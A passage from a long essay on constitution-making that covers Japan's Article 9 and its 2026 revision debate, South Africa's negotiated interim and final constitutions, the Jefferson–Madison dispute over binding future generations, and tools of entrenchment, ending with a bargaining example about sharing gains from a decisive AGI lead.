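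In 2014, Abe's cabinet made a change that many Japanese considered fundamental, without a two-thirds vote or a referendum. But the constitution's text still had some force. *イチからわかる憲法９条* (2026), a guide to Article 9 from the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, condemns the cabinet's decision but argues that constitutional limits still bind the government tightly. The party firmly opposes revision, so it has an interest in making this argument. However, the decision's wording supports it, since an unconstrained government would not have needed to tie the defence of an ally to Japan's own survival.

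### The attempt of 2026

In April 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the LDP's annual convention that she wanted to have a proposal for an amendment "in sight" by the next one. The party has since moved that convention forward to February 2027, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

She has the votes for an amendment in only one house. An amendment needs 310 of the 465 members of the House of Representatives, and the LDP alone won more than that in the February 2026 election. It also needs 166 of the 248 members of the House of Councillors, where the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, lack a majority and so are at least 42 votes short. The next election for that house is due in 2028, so until then they need opposition votes.

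The two ruling parties also disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep both of its paragraphs and add a new article that mentions the Self-Defence Forces. The Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on armed forces and provide for a national defence force. They have made more progress on an emergency clause, which could extend legislators' terms or let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law after a disaster or an attack. The parties had an outline of possible wording by July, but no committee to draft the articles.

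On 3 November, the 80th anniversary of the constitution's promulgation, about 14,000 people demonstrated outside the Diet against revision, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). The next day, an LDP member told an upper-house commission it was "extremely abnormal" that the Japanese people had never voted on whether to revise their constitution. This is unusual, and it means Japanese voters have never directly approved the text either.

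Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, argues for amending Article 9 in order to defend constitutional government. He starts from the paradox that voters broadly support Japan's military build-up but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending. Martin, in *How and Why Japan Should Amend its War-Renouncing Article 9*, thinks that a ban on armed forces that the government plainly does not observe threatens the authority of the whole constitution. He would delete the ban, but warns that vague replacement wording could allow Japan to join unlawful wars without breaching its constitution.

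This argument suits the Japan Innovation Party's plan better than the LDP's, which would leave the ban in place and add an article recognising the Self-Defence Forces. McElwain sees no need for the LDP's version, since nobody seriously threatens the forces' existence and the LDP has always held that they are constitutional. If voters rejected the article in a referendum, the forces would still exist but would have less authority.

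### How much did the text fix?

Americans wrote far more of Japan's constitution than of West Germany's, so Japan's is a better test of what an outside power can determine. Matsumoto's draft shows roughly what the cabinet would have adopted if left alone. The emperor would have remained sovereign, at least for a time. However, a private Japanese group had already published a draft that gave sovereignty to the people, and MacArthur's staff had studied it and approved of it. The occupiers' most lasting contribution may have been to take the decision away from Matsumoto's side and give Japanese liberals who held no office a share in it.

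Under the constitution, the emperor is still a symbol and the cabinet still depends on the Diet. The equality clauses that Sirota drafted also led the Diet to rewrite the civil code in 1947 and end the legal power of male household heads. But the most important change in wealth came through ordinary legislation, a 1946 land reform law under which the government bought out landlords and sold the land to their tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth, and the new owners became loyal conservative voters.

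The effect of Article 9 is harder to judge. West Germany and Japan both rebuilt their armed forces in the mid-1950s. Germany amended its constitution to do so, while Japan reinterpreted Article 9. Germany later joined combat operations in Kosovo and Afghanistan. Japan sent troops to Iraq in 2004, but only for reconstruction, and the Self-Defence Forces have never killed anyone in combat. The clause probably explains some of that difference, because Japanese governments repeatedly cited it when they turned down American requests. But Japan also had no equivalent of NATO committing it to joint defence, and much of its public opposed sending troops abroad for reasons dating from the war. Japanese governments kept military spending near 1% of national output for decades, then set out in 2022 to double it without amending Article 9.

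## How did South Africa's opponents agree on a constitution neither could dictate?

By 1990 South Africa's white minority government and its strongest opponent, the African National Congress (ANC), could each block a settlement, but neither could impose one. There was also no occupying army to hand them a draft. They spent most of the next six years arguing over how to write a constitution, and the country adopted first an interim constitution and then a final one.

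### A war nobody was winning

The National Party had governed since 1948 through apartheid, a system of laws that denied Black South Africans the vote and barred them from owning land in most of the country. When revolt spread through the Black townships in the mid-1980s, the government declared a state of emergency and detained tens of thousands of people without trial. The crackdown reduced the protests but did not make the townships accept the government's authority. In 1985 foreign banks also refused to renew their loans, which hurt an economy already barely growing.

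The ANC could not take power by force either. Its armed wing set off bombs and attacked police stations but never held territory. The ANC's main supplier of weapons, the Soviet Union, was pulling back from southern Africa by the end of the decade, which also made whites less afraid of the ANC. On 2 February 1990 President F.W. de Klerk lifted the bans on the ANC and its ally, the South African Communist Party. Nine days later he released Nelson Mandela, who had spent 27 years in prison.

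South Africa therefore came close to meeting Grossman's condition for a self-enforcing constitution, which is that no party has a big advantage in civil conflict. Even so, about 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and the 1994 election, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist party.

### How the first talks broke down

The Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA) opened in December 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *De Klerk Signs Pledge to End S. Africa White Rule*, the opening ended with De Klerk and Mandela arguing bitterly over the ANC's refusal to dissolve its armed wing and hand over its weapons.

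The government and the ANC both wanted a new constitution, but they disagreed about who should write it. An elected assembly would almost certainly have an ANC majority, so the government wanted the negotiating parties to settle as much as possible first. The ANC replied that the country had not elected the negotiators.

By CODESA's second full session, in May 1992, the dispute had narrowed to how large a majority should be needed to approve a constitution. The government wanted 75% in an elected assembly for the most sensitive parts, and a senate that could block the text. The ANC offered 70%, and 75% for the bill of rights. An alliance would need just over 25% of the seats to block a text under a 75% rule, and just over 30% under a 70% rule. The session ended without agreement, and on 26 May the ANC formally withdrew its offer, according to South African History Online.

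The ANC turned to strikes and marches. In June, Inkatha supporters killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong, and the ANC accused the police of complicity and broke off negotiations. Some of its leaders hoped mass protest could bring down the government, as the marches that began in Leipzig had helped do in East Germany. Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990* calls it a supreme historical irony that South African communists wanted to copy a revolt against communists. On 7 September, ANC marchers tried to enter Bisho, the capital of Ciskei, one of the nominally independent "homelands" the apartheid government had created for Black South Africans. Ciskei's soldiers opened fire and killed 28 marchers. The deaths strengthened the ANC's more cautious leaders, including the communist Joe Slovo.

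De Klerk and Mandela signed a Record of Understanding on 26 September. In the text, which the conflict research centre INCORE reproduces, the government accepted that a democratically elected body would write the constitution. The ANC accepted that principles agreed beforehand would bind this body and that the old legal order would continue until a new one replaced it. Inkatha's leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, withdrew from the talks in protest at the deal between the two largest parties.

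### Joe Slovo's sunset clauses

In a 1992 article for *African Communist*, Slovo, a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, addressed why the people who ran the apartheid state should let the transition happen, a question the Record of Understanding did not answer. He told The Independent that neither side had won the struggle for power, so neither could expect the other to surrender in negotiations. He would accept any compromise that did not permanently block full democracy.

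Slovo's main proposal was a "sunset clause" that would require the largest parties to govern together for a fixed number of years. He also suggested guaranteeing the jobs or pensions of existing civil servants, soldiers and police, and offering amnesty to those who disclosed what they had done. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* explains that the ANC had no civil service ready to take over, and that Slovo thought it safer to work with the old officials than to give them a reason for sabotage.

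Many in the ANC were appalled. Pallo Jordan, one of its senior leaders, warned that by accepting such terms for the police and army the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre", as Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa* reported. He had a point, since officers who kept their posts would keep the means to overthrow an elected government, but they already had those means. In terms of self-enforcement, Slovo's plan gave them salaries and pensions that they would lose by using force. The ANC's leadership adopted most of the plan in November 1992.

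In the version the parties finally agreed on, any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president. Green Left's *South Africa's interim constitution passed* notes that the president had to consult the deputies but they had no veto. The National Party won 82 seats in 1994, just enough to give De Klerk the post. He announced his party's departure from the government in May 1996, the day after the constitution-making assembly passed a final text with no compulsory coalition. Shared government was meant to last five years but lasted about two. It seems to have mattered most because it gave the National Party a reason to hold the election at all.

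### Two constitutions, five steps

New talks began in April 1993 with 26 parties. That month a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, the popular leader of the Communist Party. Mandela appealed for calm on television, and fear of a wider war pushed the negotiators to set a date for the election. They finished an interim constitution in November.

| Step | Who took it | What problem it solved |
|---|---|---|
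| Interim constitution with binding principles, November 1993 | Unelected negotiators | Minorities would not give up power without a say in the final rules |
| Enactment, December 1993 | The last apartheid parliament | Courts, police and officials needed continuous legal authority |
| Election, April 1994 | All adult citizens | Nobody at the talks had a mandate from the country |
| Final constitution, May 1996 | An elected Constitutional Assembly of 490 | A lasting constitution had to come from the people's representatives |
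| Certification, December 1996 | A new Constitutional Court | Neither side trusted the other to judge whether the final text kept the bargain |

The Constitutional Court later explained this design in its September 1996 judgment (reproduced by MalawiLII). It said the interim constitution was written by negotiators without a mandate and had "no claim to lasting legitimacy". The assembly could change anything in it except the 34 Constitutional Principles, which the preamble called a "solemn pact".

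The principles were mostly broad. The final constitution had to provide for one sovereign state, votes for all adults, a supreme constitution, independent judges, enforceable rights and, in general, proportional representation. Several protected particular groups. Traditional leaders kept a recognised role, employers and workers got collective bargaining, and the provinces' powers could not be "substantially less" than under the interim constitution. Early in 1994, negotiators added the last principle, on self-determination for cultural communities, to draw Afrikaner nationalists into the election.

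The two houses of the new parliament sat together as the Constitutional Assembly and had two years to pass a constitution by a two-thirds majority. With nearly 63% of the national vote, the ANC held 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of the 327 it needed. Mandela wrote in his memoirs that he was relieved by the shortfall, because people would otherwise have called the document an ANC constitution.

The ANC's opponents could not block a constitution indefinitely, though. If the assembly failed to reach two-thirds, the interim constitution allowed a text with simple majority support to go to a referendum, where 60% of voters could approve it. The ANC had just won more than 60% of the vote in the election. It needed other parties' votes to avoid delay, and those parties knew that refusing every compromise might leave them with a worse text.

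The assembly held public meetings around the country and received about two million submissions, most of them signatures on petitions. But the parties settled some of the most divisive points, including property and employers' power to lock out workers, in private bargaining shortly before the deadline. On 8 May 1996, about 86% of the members voted for the text. Inkatha had boycotted the assembly.

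### The court sends the text back

The court had eleven judges. It received objections from five political parties and 84 other groups and individuals, and heard argument for nine days in July. On 6 September it refused to certify the text. Its main grounds were these:

- Parliament could have amended the constitution without any special procedure, and the bill of rights had no more protection than the rest.
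- The text shielded two ordinary statutes from constitutional review.
- It did not protect individual employers' right to bargain collectively.
- It did not adequately secure the independence of the Auditor-General, the Public Protector (who investigates official misconduct) and the commission overseeing the civil service.
- It lacked a proper framework for local government and its finances.
- The provinces had substantially weaker powers than under the interim constitution.

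The judges called the provinces' powers the most difficult question. They compared the two constitutions power by power and found that the provinces had lost powers over policing, local government, education and traditional leaders. These losses would not have been decisive by themselves. The decisive change was to the rules for conflicts between national and provincial laws, which now favoured national law in every field where both levels could legislate.

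The assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, according to ConstitutionNet's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution*. Changing the bill of rights now required two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, and changing the founding values in the first section required three-quarters of the Assembly. The court approved the text on 4 December after another hearing. It found that the text reduced the provinces' powers, but not substantially, according to a summary by the legal database LawLibrary. Mandela signed the constitution on 10 December at Sharpeville, where police had killed 69 protesters in 1960.

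The court's refusal showed minority parties that the principles were binding. Even Inkatha, which had stayed out of the assembly but argued for the provinces in court, gained something. Still, this was an easy test of the ANC's willingness to obey judges. The court had praised the text as a "monumental achievement" and said the faults should be simple to correct, and the ANC gave up little by correcting them.

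### Arato's "post-sovereign" founding

The political theorist Andrew Arato, in *Post Sovereign Constitution Making* (2016), treats South Africa as the most developed example of a model in which no single body ever gets to speak for the whole nation unbound by existing rules. The parties negotiate interim rules, the old law stays in force until new law replaces it, and the elected assembly works within limits that a court can enforce. In the revolutionary model that Sieyès described, an assembly does have that unbound power. Arato finds earlier versions of the post-sovereign model in Spain in the late 1970s and in the round-table talks that ended communist rule in Hungary and some of its neighbours.

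This method divides up the founding paradox without resolving it. The negotiators had no mandate, and the parliament that enacted their text excluded the Black majority, yet their principles bound an assembly that the whole country had elected. The Heritage Portal points out the oddity that an unelected court could reject the work of the country's most democratic body by applying principles that unelected negotiators had written. A partial answer is that the principles applied only until the court certified the text. After that, parliament could amend the constitution through the ordinary amendment procedure.

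Other countries have used a two-stage process with less success. Iraq had an interim law in 2004 and an elected assembly in 2005, but most Sunni Arabs boycotted the election, and the drafters made the main deals without them. Nepal adopted an interim constitution in 2007 and needed two elected assemblies and eight years to replace it. The South African process probably worked because the two main parties already knew that neither could win alone. The process gave them a way to act on that knowledge, but it could not have created the balance of power between them.

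### Why give judges so much power?

For most of its history the South African parliament could pass any law it liked, and the National Party showed little interest in a bill of rights while it controlled that parliament. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) offers an explanation for why such parties change their minds. Politicians who expect to keep winning elections have little use for judges who can overrule them, but those who may lose want a court as insurance, because it limits what the winners can do to them.

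The National Party fits the theory well. It first asked for a permanent share of executive power, and settled for rights enforced by courts when the ANC refused. The theory doesn't explain as well why the ANC agreed, since the ANC expected to win elections for years. But the ANC had its own reasons to agree, because the old government had jailed many of its leaders, often without trial, and the ANC had committed itself to a bill of rights in 1988.

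Ran Hirschl gives a more critical account in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), which uses South Africa as one of four cases. He argues that political elites who feel threatened by democracy, together with their allies in business and the law, move important decisions to the courts to protect their property from new majorities. On this view, the bill of rights was mainly a way for whites to keep their wealth after giving up control of the government.

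Hirschl's theory describes the old government's motives better than it describes what the court did. Mandela, not the outgoing elite, appointed the judges, mostly from a commission's shortlist. He made Arthur Chaskalson, who had helped defend him at his 1963–64 trial, the court's president. In 1995 the court abolished the death penalty, which the National Party supported. During certification it rejected demands that the state always pay market value for property it takes. In 2002 it ordered the government to make available a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies.

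None of these rulings moved much wealth from rich to poor, as Hirschl could object, but the governments that could have moved it seldom sought the court's approval.

### Elections and courts

South Africans have voted in national elections every five years since 1994. The hardest test came on 29 May 2024, when the ANC lost its majority for the first time, with its share of the vote falling to 40% from 57% five years earlier. President Cyril Ramaphosa accepted the result and formed a coalition with the Democratic Alliance, until then the main opposition party, and several smaller parties. Power changed hands only in part, because the ANC still leads the government, and nobody yet knows how it would behave if voters removed it altogether.

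uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), the party of former president Jacob Zuma, came third with about 15%. It alleged fraud and asked the Constitutional Court to stop parliament from meeting. The court dismissed the case, and the party's members took their seats within weeks. MK also wants to end the constitution's supremacy over parliament, so almost one voter in seven backed a party that would undo a central part of the settlement.

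The courts have ruled against powerful people, who have mostly obeyed. In 2021 the Constitutional Court sentenced former president Jacob Zuma to 15 months in prison for defying an order to testify about corruption, and he handed himself over to the police. More than 350 people died in the riots that followed.

### Wealth and land

Wealth has changed hands much less than political power has. *Estimating the Distribution of Household Wealth in South Africa* (Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin, 2020) found that the richest tenth of adults owned 86% of household wealth, with no sign that wealth inequality had fallen since apartheid. In the official income survey for 2022 and 2023, households headed by white people had nearly five times the average income of those headed by Black Africans. But many Black South Africans have joined the middle and upper classes, which has increased inequality among Black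 people.

Land has become the main symbol of this failure. A 1913 law barred Black South Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country and were later expanded to 13%. In the government's 2017 land audit, whites owned 72% of the farmland owned by individuals, though this figure excludes land owned by companies and trusts.

Section 25 of the constitution protects property and provides for land reform. The state may expropriate property in the public interest, which expressly includes land reform, but must pay "just and equitable" compensation. Market value is only one factor in setting the amount. Others include how the owner acquired the land and how much the state invested in it. People who lost land through racist laws after 19 June 1913, when the Natives Land Act took effect, can claim it back or receive other redress. Most colonial conquest happened before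 that date, so the clause offers no restitution for it.

In 2018 the ANC decided to amend section 25 to say explicitly that compensation could be zero. The vote in December 2021 was 204 to 145, well short of the 267 that entrenchment required. The ANC and the Economic Freedom Fighters, a small radical left party, had 274 seats between them, enough to pass it. But the Economic Freedom Fighters wanted the state to take custody of all land, so they considered the amendment too weak and used their votes to block it.

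Parliament then tried an ordinary statute, the Expropriation Act, which Ramaphosa signed in January 2025. It lists cases in which paying nothing may be just and equitable, such as when an owner has abandoned land or leaves it idle while waiting for its price to rise. The Act takes effect only once the president proclaims it, and he had not done so by mid-2026, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*.

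The Western Cape High Court heard three challenges to the Act together from 3 to 7 August 2026. Hawker (2026) reported in *Unpacked* that one came from the DA, which sits in the government. The others came from AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaner interests, and the legal arm of the Institute of Race Relations, a classical liberal think tank. AfriForum (2026) asked the court to declare the disputed provisions invalid. On the other side, AFRA (2026), a land rights group, argued that section 25 requires "restitutionary equality" and allows compensation to vary with the purpose of an expropriation.

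Dean Macpherson, the minister responsible for the Act, belongs to the DA. According to SABC News' *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case* (2026), he took no legal position on the Act and said he would abide by the court's decision, and the judges asked why. The Daily Friend, which the Institute of Race Relations publishes, reported that the hearing ended with a postponement to later in the year. If the High Court strikes down any part of the Act, the Constitutional Court will have to confirm the order.

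### Was it a surrender?

Critics on the left think the ANC won political office in 1994 but gave up control of the economy. The economist Sampie Terreblanche, in *Lost in Transformation* (2012), argued that ANC leaders made far-reaching concessions to big business in private while the public watched the constitutional talks. The legal theorist Joel Modiri objects to the constitution itself, because it treats the distribution of land and wealth that conquest produced as a lawful starting point.

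Defenders of the settlement reply that the ANC had not won a war and so could not dictate terms. An essay on Politicsweb presents the sunset clauses as a tactical retreat of the kind Lenin had recommended. This is a strong defence of the decision to compromise in 1993, but it does not explain why so little land changed hands in the decades after the coalition ended.

The evidence suggests that in those decades governments slowed land reform more than the constitution's text did. The ANC planned to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years but had transferred only about 10% by the late 2010s. In 2017 a panel chaired by Kgalema Motlanthe, a former president, concluded that corruption, weak administration, a lack of political will and the diversion of land to people with connections had been more serious obstacles than compensation. The lawyer Tembeka Ngcukaitobi likewise puts much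 of the responsibility on the state in *Land Matters* (2021). From 2004 to 2009 the ANC had more than two-thirds of the Assembly and governed all nine provinces, so it could have rewritten section 25 without any other party's vote, but it didn't try.

But a government may choose not to redistribute property because it fears that investors will leave, and that fear comes from the distribution of wealth the settlement preserved. So the critics could be right that the settlement limited redistribution, even if the property clause itself did not.

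The same disagreement appears in assessments for the constitution's thirtieth anniversary. *The Constitution's promise is still contested and still unfinished* (Pongweni, 2026) brought together three commentators who agreed that the constitution had not delivered what it promised, but disagreed on whether to blame unequal economic power, weak implementation or the constitution's design. Andries Nel, the deputy justice minister, said that the constitution could not by itself overcome inequality inherited from the past, according to SAnews' *The Constitution is a tool to carve out South Africa's future* (2026). That is plainly true, but it is also a convenient argument for a member of the government.

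Ramaphosa has tried to revive the method of the 1990s with a National Dialogue, a series of public meetings meant to produce agreement on the country's main problems. The DA refused to take part. Several foundations, including those named after Steve Biko, Desmond Tutu and De Klerk, pulled out shortly before the first convention in August 2025, complaining of haste and government control. The main parties stayed in the 1993 negotiations because each expected to do worse by leaving, whereas the Dialogue's organisers had no comparable way to keep participants from leaving.

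## How far should founders bind the people who come after them?

About half of South Africans were born after their constitution took effect and had no say in it. Thomas Jefferson thought no constitution could rightfully bind such people for long. He made this argument in a letter from Paris dated 6 September 1789, reprinted as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

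Jefferson started from the premise that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". (Usufruct is the right to use property and take its income without owning it.) He argued that if a man could pledge the income of his land for generations to come, he could spend what his descendants needed to live on, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a whole society. The historian Herbert Sloan writes in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993) that this idea was a cliché by Jefferson's day. But Jefferson also tried to calculate how long one generation's decisions could last.

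Jefferson began with a simplified case in which a whole generation turns 21 on the same day and dies 34 years later. At 21 it could take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 it could do so for only one year. Real generations overlap, so he asked instead how long it takes until most of the adults who made a decision are dead. He used a table by the naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. If that many people were born each year and lived to those ages, there would always be 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

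In one of his examples, the French borrow money in Genoa, spend it on food and drink, and promise to pay nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year for ever. Those terms are fair to the lender, since they work out at almost exactly 5% a year with compound interest. But he was worried because the people who spent the money would pay almost none of it back.

The figure of 19 years depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 81 and the population stayed constant, half of all adults would die in 30 years. The 19-year figure also assumes a constant population. In a growing country, people who had no say in the constitution would become a majority sooner.

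Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws doesn't adequately protect later generations, because repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse. He wrote that the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. This is the strongest part of his letter, and it doesn't depend on the mortality table. A bad rule that stays in force until someone organises a majority against it can outlast its support by decades.

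### Madison's reply

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison doubted that a government revised so often could keep the respect people give to old institutions. He also thought a fixed expiry date would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and could leave the country with no government if people failed to agree on a new constitution in time.

On debts, Madison argued that the living inherit improvements as well as land. A war fought to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, so they can fairly be asked to help pay for it, even after 19 years. His test was whether a generation passes on more in debts than in benefits. That is a better rule than Jefferson's, and it still rules out the Genoese loan.

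Madison also pointed out that most property rights depend on ordinary laws. If those laws all lapsed on the same date, owners and their rivals would fight over what replaced them, and property would lose value as that date approached.

Finally, he defended tacit consent, the idea that people accept a law if they don't object to it. He argued that even majority rule depends on it. Nobody is naturally bound by a majority, so people must agree to be, and without tacit consent each person would have to agree explicitly on reaching adulthood. This is a serious problem for Jefferson, whose calculation relies on majorities. But silence is poor evidence of consent when objecting achieves nothing, and under Article V of the American constitution, thirteen states can block a change that everyone else wants.

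Madison did not reject the principle altogether. He said he would be glad to see Congress adopt it as a curb on unjust burdens, though he had little hope that it would.

### Fixed dates for revision in France

The French had much the same argument in 1791, while finishing their first constitution. *La «constitución generacional» en el pensamiento revolucionario francés* (Fernández Sarasola, 2019) describes a split between the followers of Sieyès, who wanted the nation to revisit its constitution at fixed intervals, and deputies who thought this dangerous. Jérôme Pétion proposed a revision every 20 years, with the first after no more than ten. Nicolas Frochot warned that the constitution's enemies would wait for the date and then attack. Isaac Le Chapelier expected a financial crisis as the date drew near.

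A fixed date can also restrict the living, if they may not change anything until then. One deputy, Jean-Baptiste Salle, wanted to ban changes for about twenty years because he thought the French would need a generation to lose the habits of servitude. The Assembly dropped the fixed dates but kept its slow amendment procedure. It also declared that the nation could always change its constitution, which made the procedure barely binding.

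Condorcet's draft of February 1793, the *Plan de Constitution présenté à la Convention nationale*, had a more practical scheme, which required the legislature to call a convention to revise the constitution in its twentieth year. The convention would sit at least fifty leagues from the legislature and for no more than a year. Voters would decide on its proposals, and all existing authorities would carry on until voters accepted a new text. If voters rejected the first version, the convention would ask them about the disputed points and try once more. The scheme addressed Madison's fear of a gap in government, because the old constitution would stay in force if the revision failed.

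The Jacobins dropped the compulsory review but kept Condorcet's principle. Article 28 of the declaration of rights in their *Acte constitutionnel* of June 1793 stated that a people always has the right to change its constitution, and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. The article never took effect, and rulers who refused to hold elections were a greater danger to the French of 1793 than constraints imposed by past founders.

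### Can a people bind itself?

Modern defenders of entrenchment often begin with Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard example of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices so that one's present judgment is carried out. A constitution might similarly bind a people that expects to panic or lose its temper.

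The political theorist Stephen Holmes applied the idea to democracy in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), arguing that some restrictions create the power they seem to limit. A majority cannot decide anything until there are rules on who votes and how, and it will struggle to correct its mistakes if critics cannot speak. People who inherit such rules can start governing at once. This is a good answer to Jefferson on elections and free speech, but it does much less to justify rules that a democracy could manage without, such as equal Senate seats for every state or Japan's ban on armed forces.

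In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster changed his mind and argued that constitution-makers mostly try to bind other people. The five foundings largely support this view. The West Germans of 1949 were guarding against future extremists, not their own weakness. The French deputies who barred themselves from the next legislature came closer to binding themselves as Ulysses did, though their motives were mixed. South Africa's parties accepted limits on themselves to get limits on each other. That is more like a contract, which justifies the rules to the people who made it but not to later generations.

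Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, thinks both sides wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, founders who bind others have not necessarily done anything wrong. But their successors still need some reason to accept the rules.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a different objection in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998). Ulysses knows that the Sirens will drive him mad, whereas voters who want to change their constitution usually just disagree with it, as many people did when it was written. Waldron imagines a woman who settles her religious doubts, locks away her theology books and tells a friend never to return the key. Months later the doubts come back and she asks for the key. A friend who refuses is taking one side of an argument she is still having with herself. *Constitutional precommitment* (2009) sets out Waldron's related objection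 that the sailors only had to follow instructions, whereas judges must decide for themselves what a constitutional right means.

Waldron is persuasive about contested questions of rights, on which founders have no special wisdom. His argument is weaker when a majority wants to cancel the next election, since that would stop people from acting on their disagreements. David Estlund notes that disagreement alone is not enough for Waldron's argument, which also requires every view about rights to be open to reasonable objection. But then majority rule is open to reasonable objection too, and Madison's problem returns. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, adds that Waldron underestimates how complicated the institutions of self-government are. A legislature is only one imperfect way for a people to govern itself, as Jefferson's complaints about factions and bribery suggest.

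### What each tool costs when founders are wrong

The case for binding successors is therefore strongest for the rules they need in order to change everything else. For other rules, the case depends largely on how hard it is to undo a mistake.

| Tool | If the founders were wrong | If the founders were right |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A minority can keep the bad rule | A brief or narrow majority cannot remove the good one |
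| Unamendable clause | Successors must evade it, replace the constitution or live with it | Even a large majority has no clear legal way to remove it |
| Temporary protection | The harm is protected until a set date | The rule loses its protection on that date |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends by itself | Opponents can end it by blocking renewal |
| Scheduled review | Successors get a regular chance to fix it | The rule has to survive every review |
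| Leaving the question to later law | Successors have nothing to undo | People who wanted a guarantee go without one |

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed how large a majority a group should require for its decisions. A larger required majority makes it less likely that others will impose a harmful decision on you, but it also makes agreement slower. They thought people should choose the size that minimises the harm and delay combined, so decisions that could do more harm should require larger majorities.

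Unamendable clauses are the riskiest tool. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that even agreement in parliament and strong public support may not be enough to change one. Yet these clauses have become much more common. Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) found them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 54% of those from 1989 to 2013. A separate count in *Eternity clause* finds them in 59 of 193 constitutions in force.

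Germany's Article 79(3) protects principles that few Germans regret, but other founders have made worse choices. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after a left-wing revolution, put collective ownership of the main means of production beyond amendment. In 1989 parliament removed this from the list of protected principles and went on to allow privatisation, which most politicians had wanted and the clause had delayed. Honduras made its ban on presidential re-election unamendable in 1982. The army removed a president in 2009 after his opponents accused him of trying to get around the ban, but judges still set the ban aside in 2015.

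Protecting a provision from amendment for only a limited time reduces the harm it can do but does not prevent it. John Rutledge, a South Carolina planter who held about 300 people in slavery, proposed the clause that barred amendments to the American constitution's protection of the slave trade until 1808, as Fernández Sarasola recounts. In the four years before 1808, slave traders brought nearly 40,000 Africans into Charleston.

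Sunset clauses appeal to people who fear that a rule could be used against them. The American Sedition Act of 1798, which the governing party used to prosecute its critics, expired on the last day of the presidential term, so the party's opponents could not later use it against the party. South Africa's sunset clauses reassured a party that was about to lose power. But sunset clauses suit transitional arrangements better than rights meant to be permanent, because anyone who dislikes such a right only has to wait and then block its renewal.

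New York has a scheduled review much like Condorcet's. Every twenty years the state must ask voters whether they want a constitutional convention. This partly answers Jefferson's complaint, since nobody has to campaign to get the question asked. In 2017 about 83% voted no, after trade unions warned that a convention could take away pension rights. Their fear was similar to Madison's, but the vote caused no gap in government or financial crisis. Of the six tools, scheduled review seems to give successors the most freedom for the least disruption, at least where the old rules continue until voters approve new ones.

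Leaving a question to later law is even easier, and it helped Japan avoid constitutional amendments. But it can make a bargain fail if one side already knows it will control the later law, as happened with Iraq's oil.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Buchanan and Tullock also explained why people with opposing interests might agree on rules at all. People choosing a tax rate know what it will cost them, but when they choose the procedure for setting taxes over the next fifty years, they can't be sure whether they or their children will be rich or poor, or in the majority, so they have reason to choose a procedure that is fair to everyone. Buchanan later called this the veil of uncertainty. John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people forget who they are. Buchanan's veil describes uncertainty that people actually face, but it leaves them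 knowing more about their own prospects.

This gives founders a reason to make rules last. If a constitution expired in 19 years, as Jefferson wanted, its drafters could more easily guess who would benefit from each clause and would bargain harder.

West Germany in 1949 fits the theory fairly well. Neither of the two main parties could know who would win the first election, which the Christian Democrats won by less than two percentage points. In other foundings, the participants had little uncertainty about where their interests lay on the most divisive questions. American slaveholders knew they owned slaves, and South Africa's National Party knew it would lose the election.

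Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the idea to AGI. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Suppose also that each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner ends up four tenfold increases above the loser, so an even chance of winning or losing is worth two tenfold increases, or 100 units for certain. A deal that gave each country 5,000 units would give both fifty times that amount.

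The gains shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

If *p* is the chance that the United States wins, the amount left to share is

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

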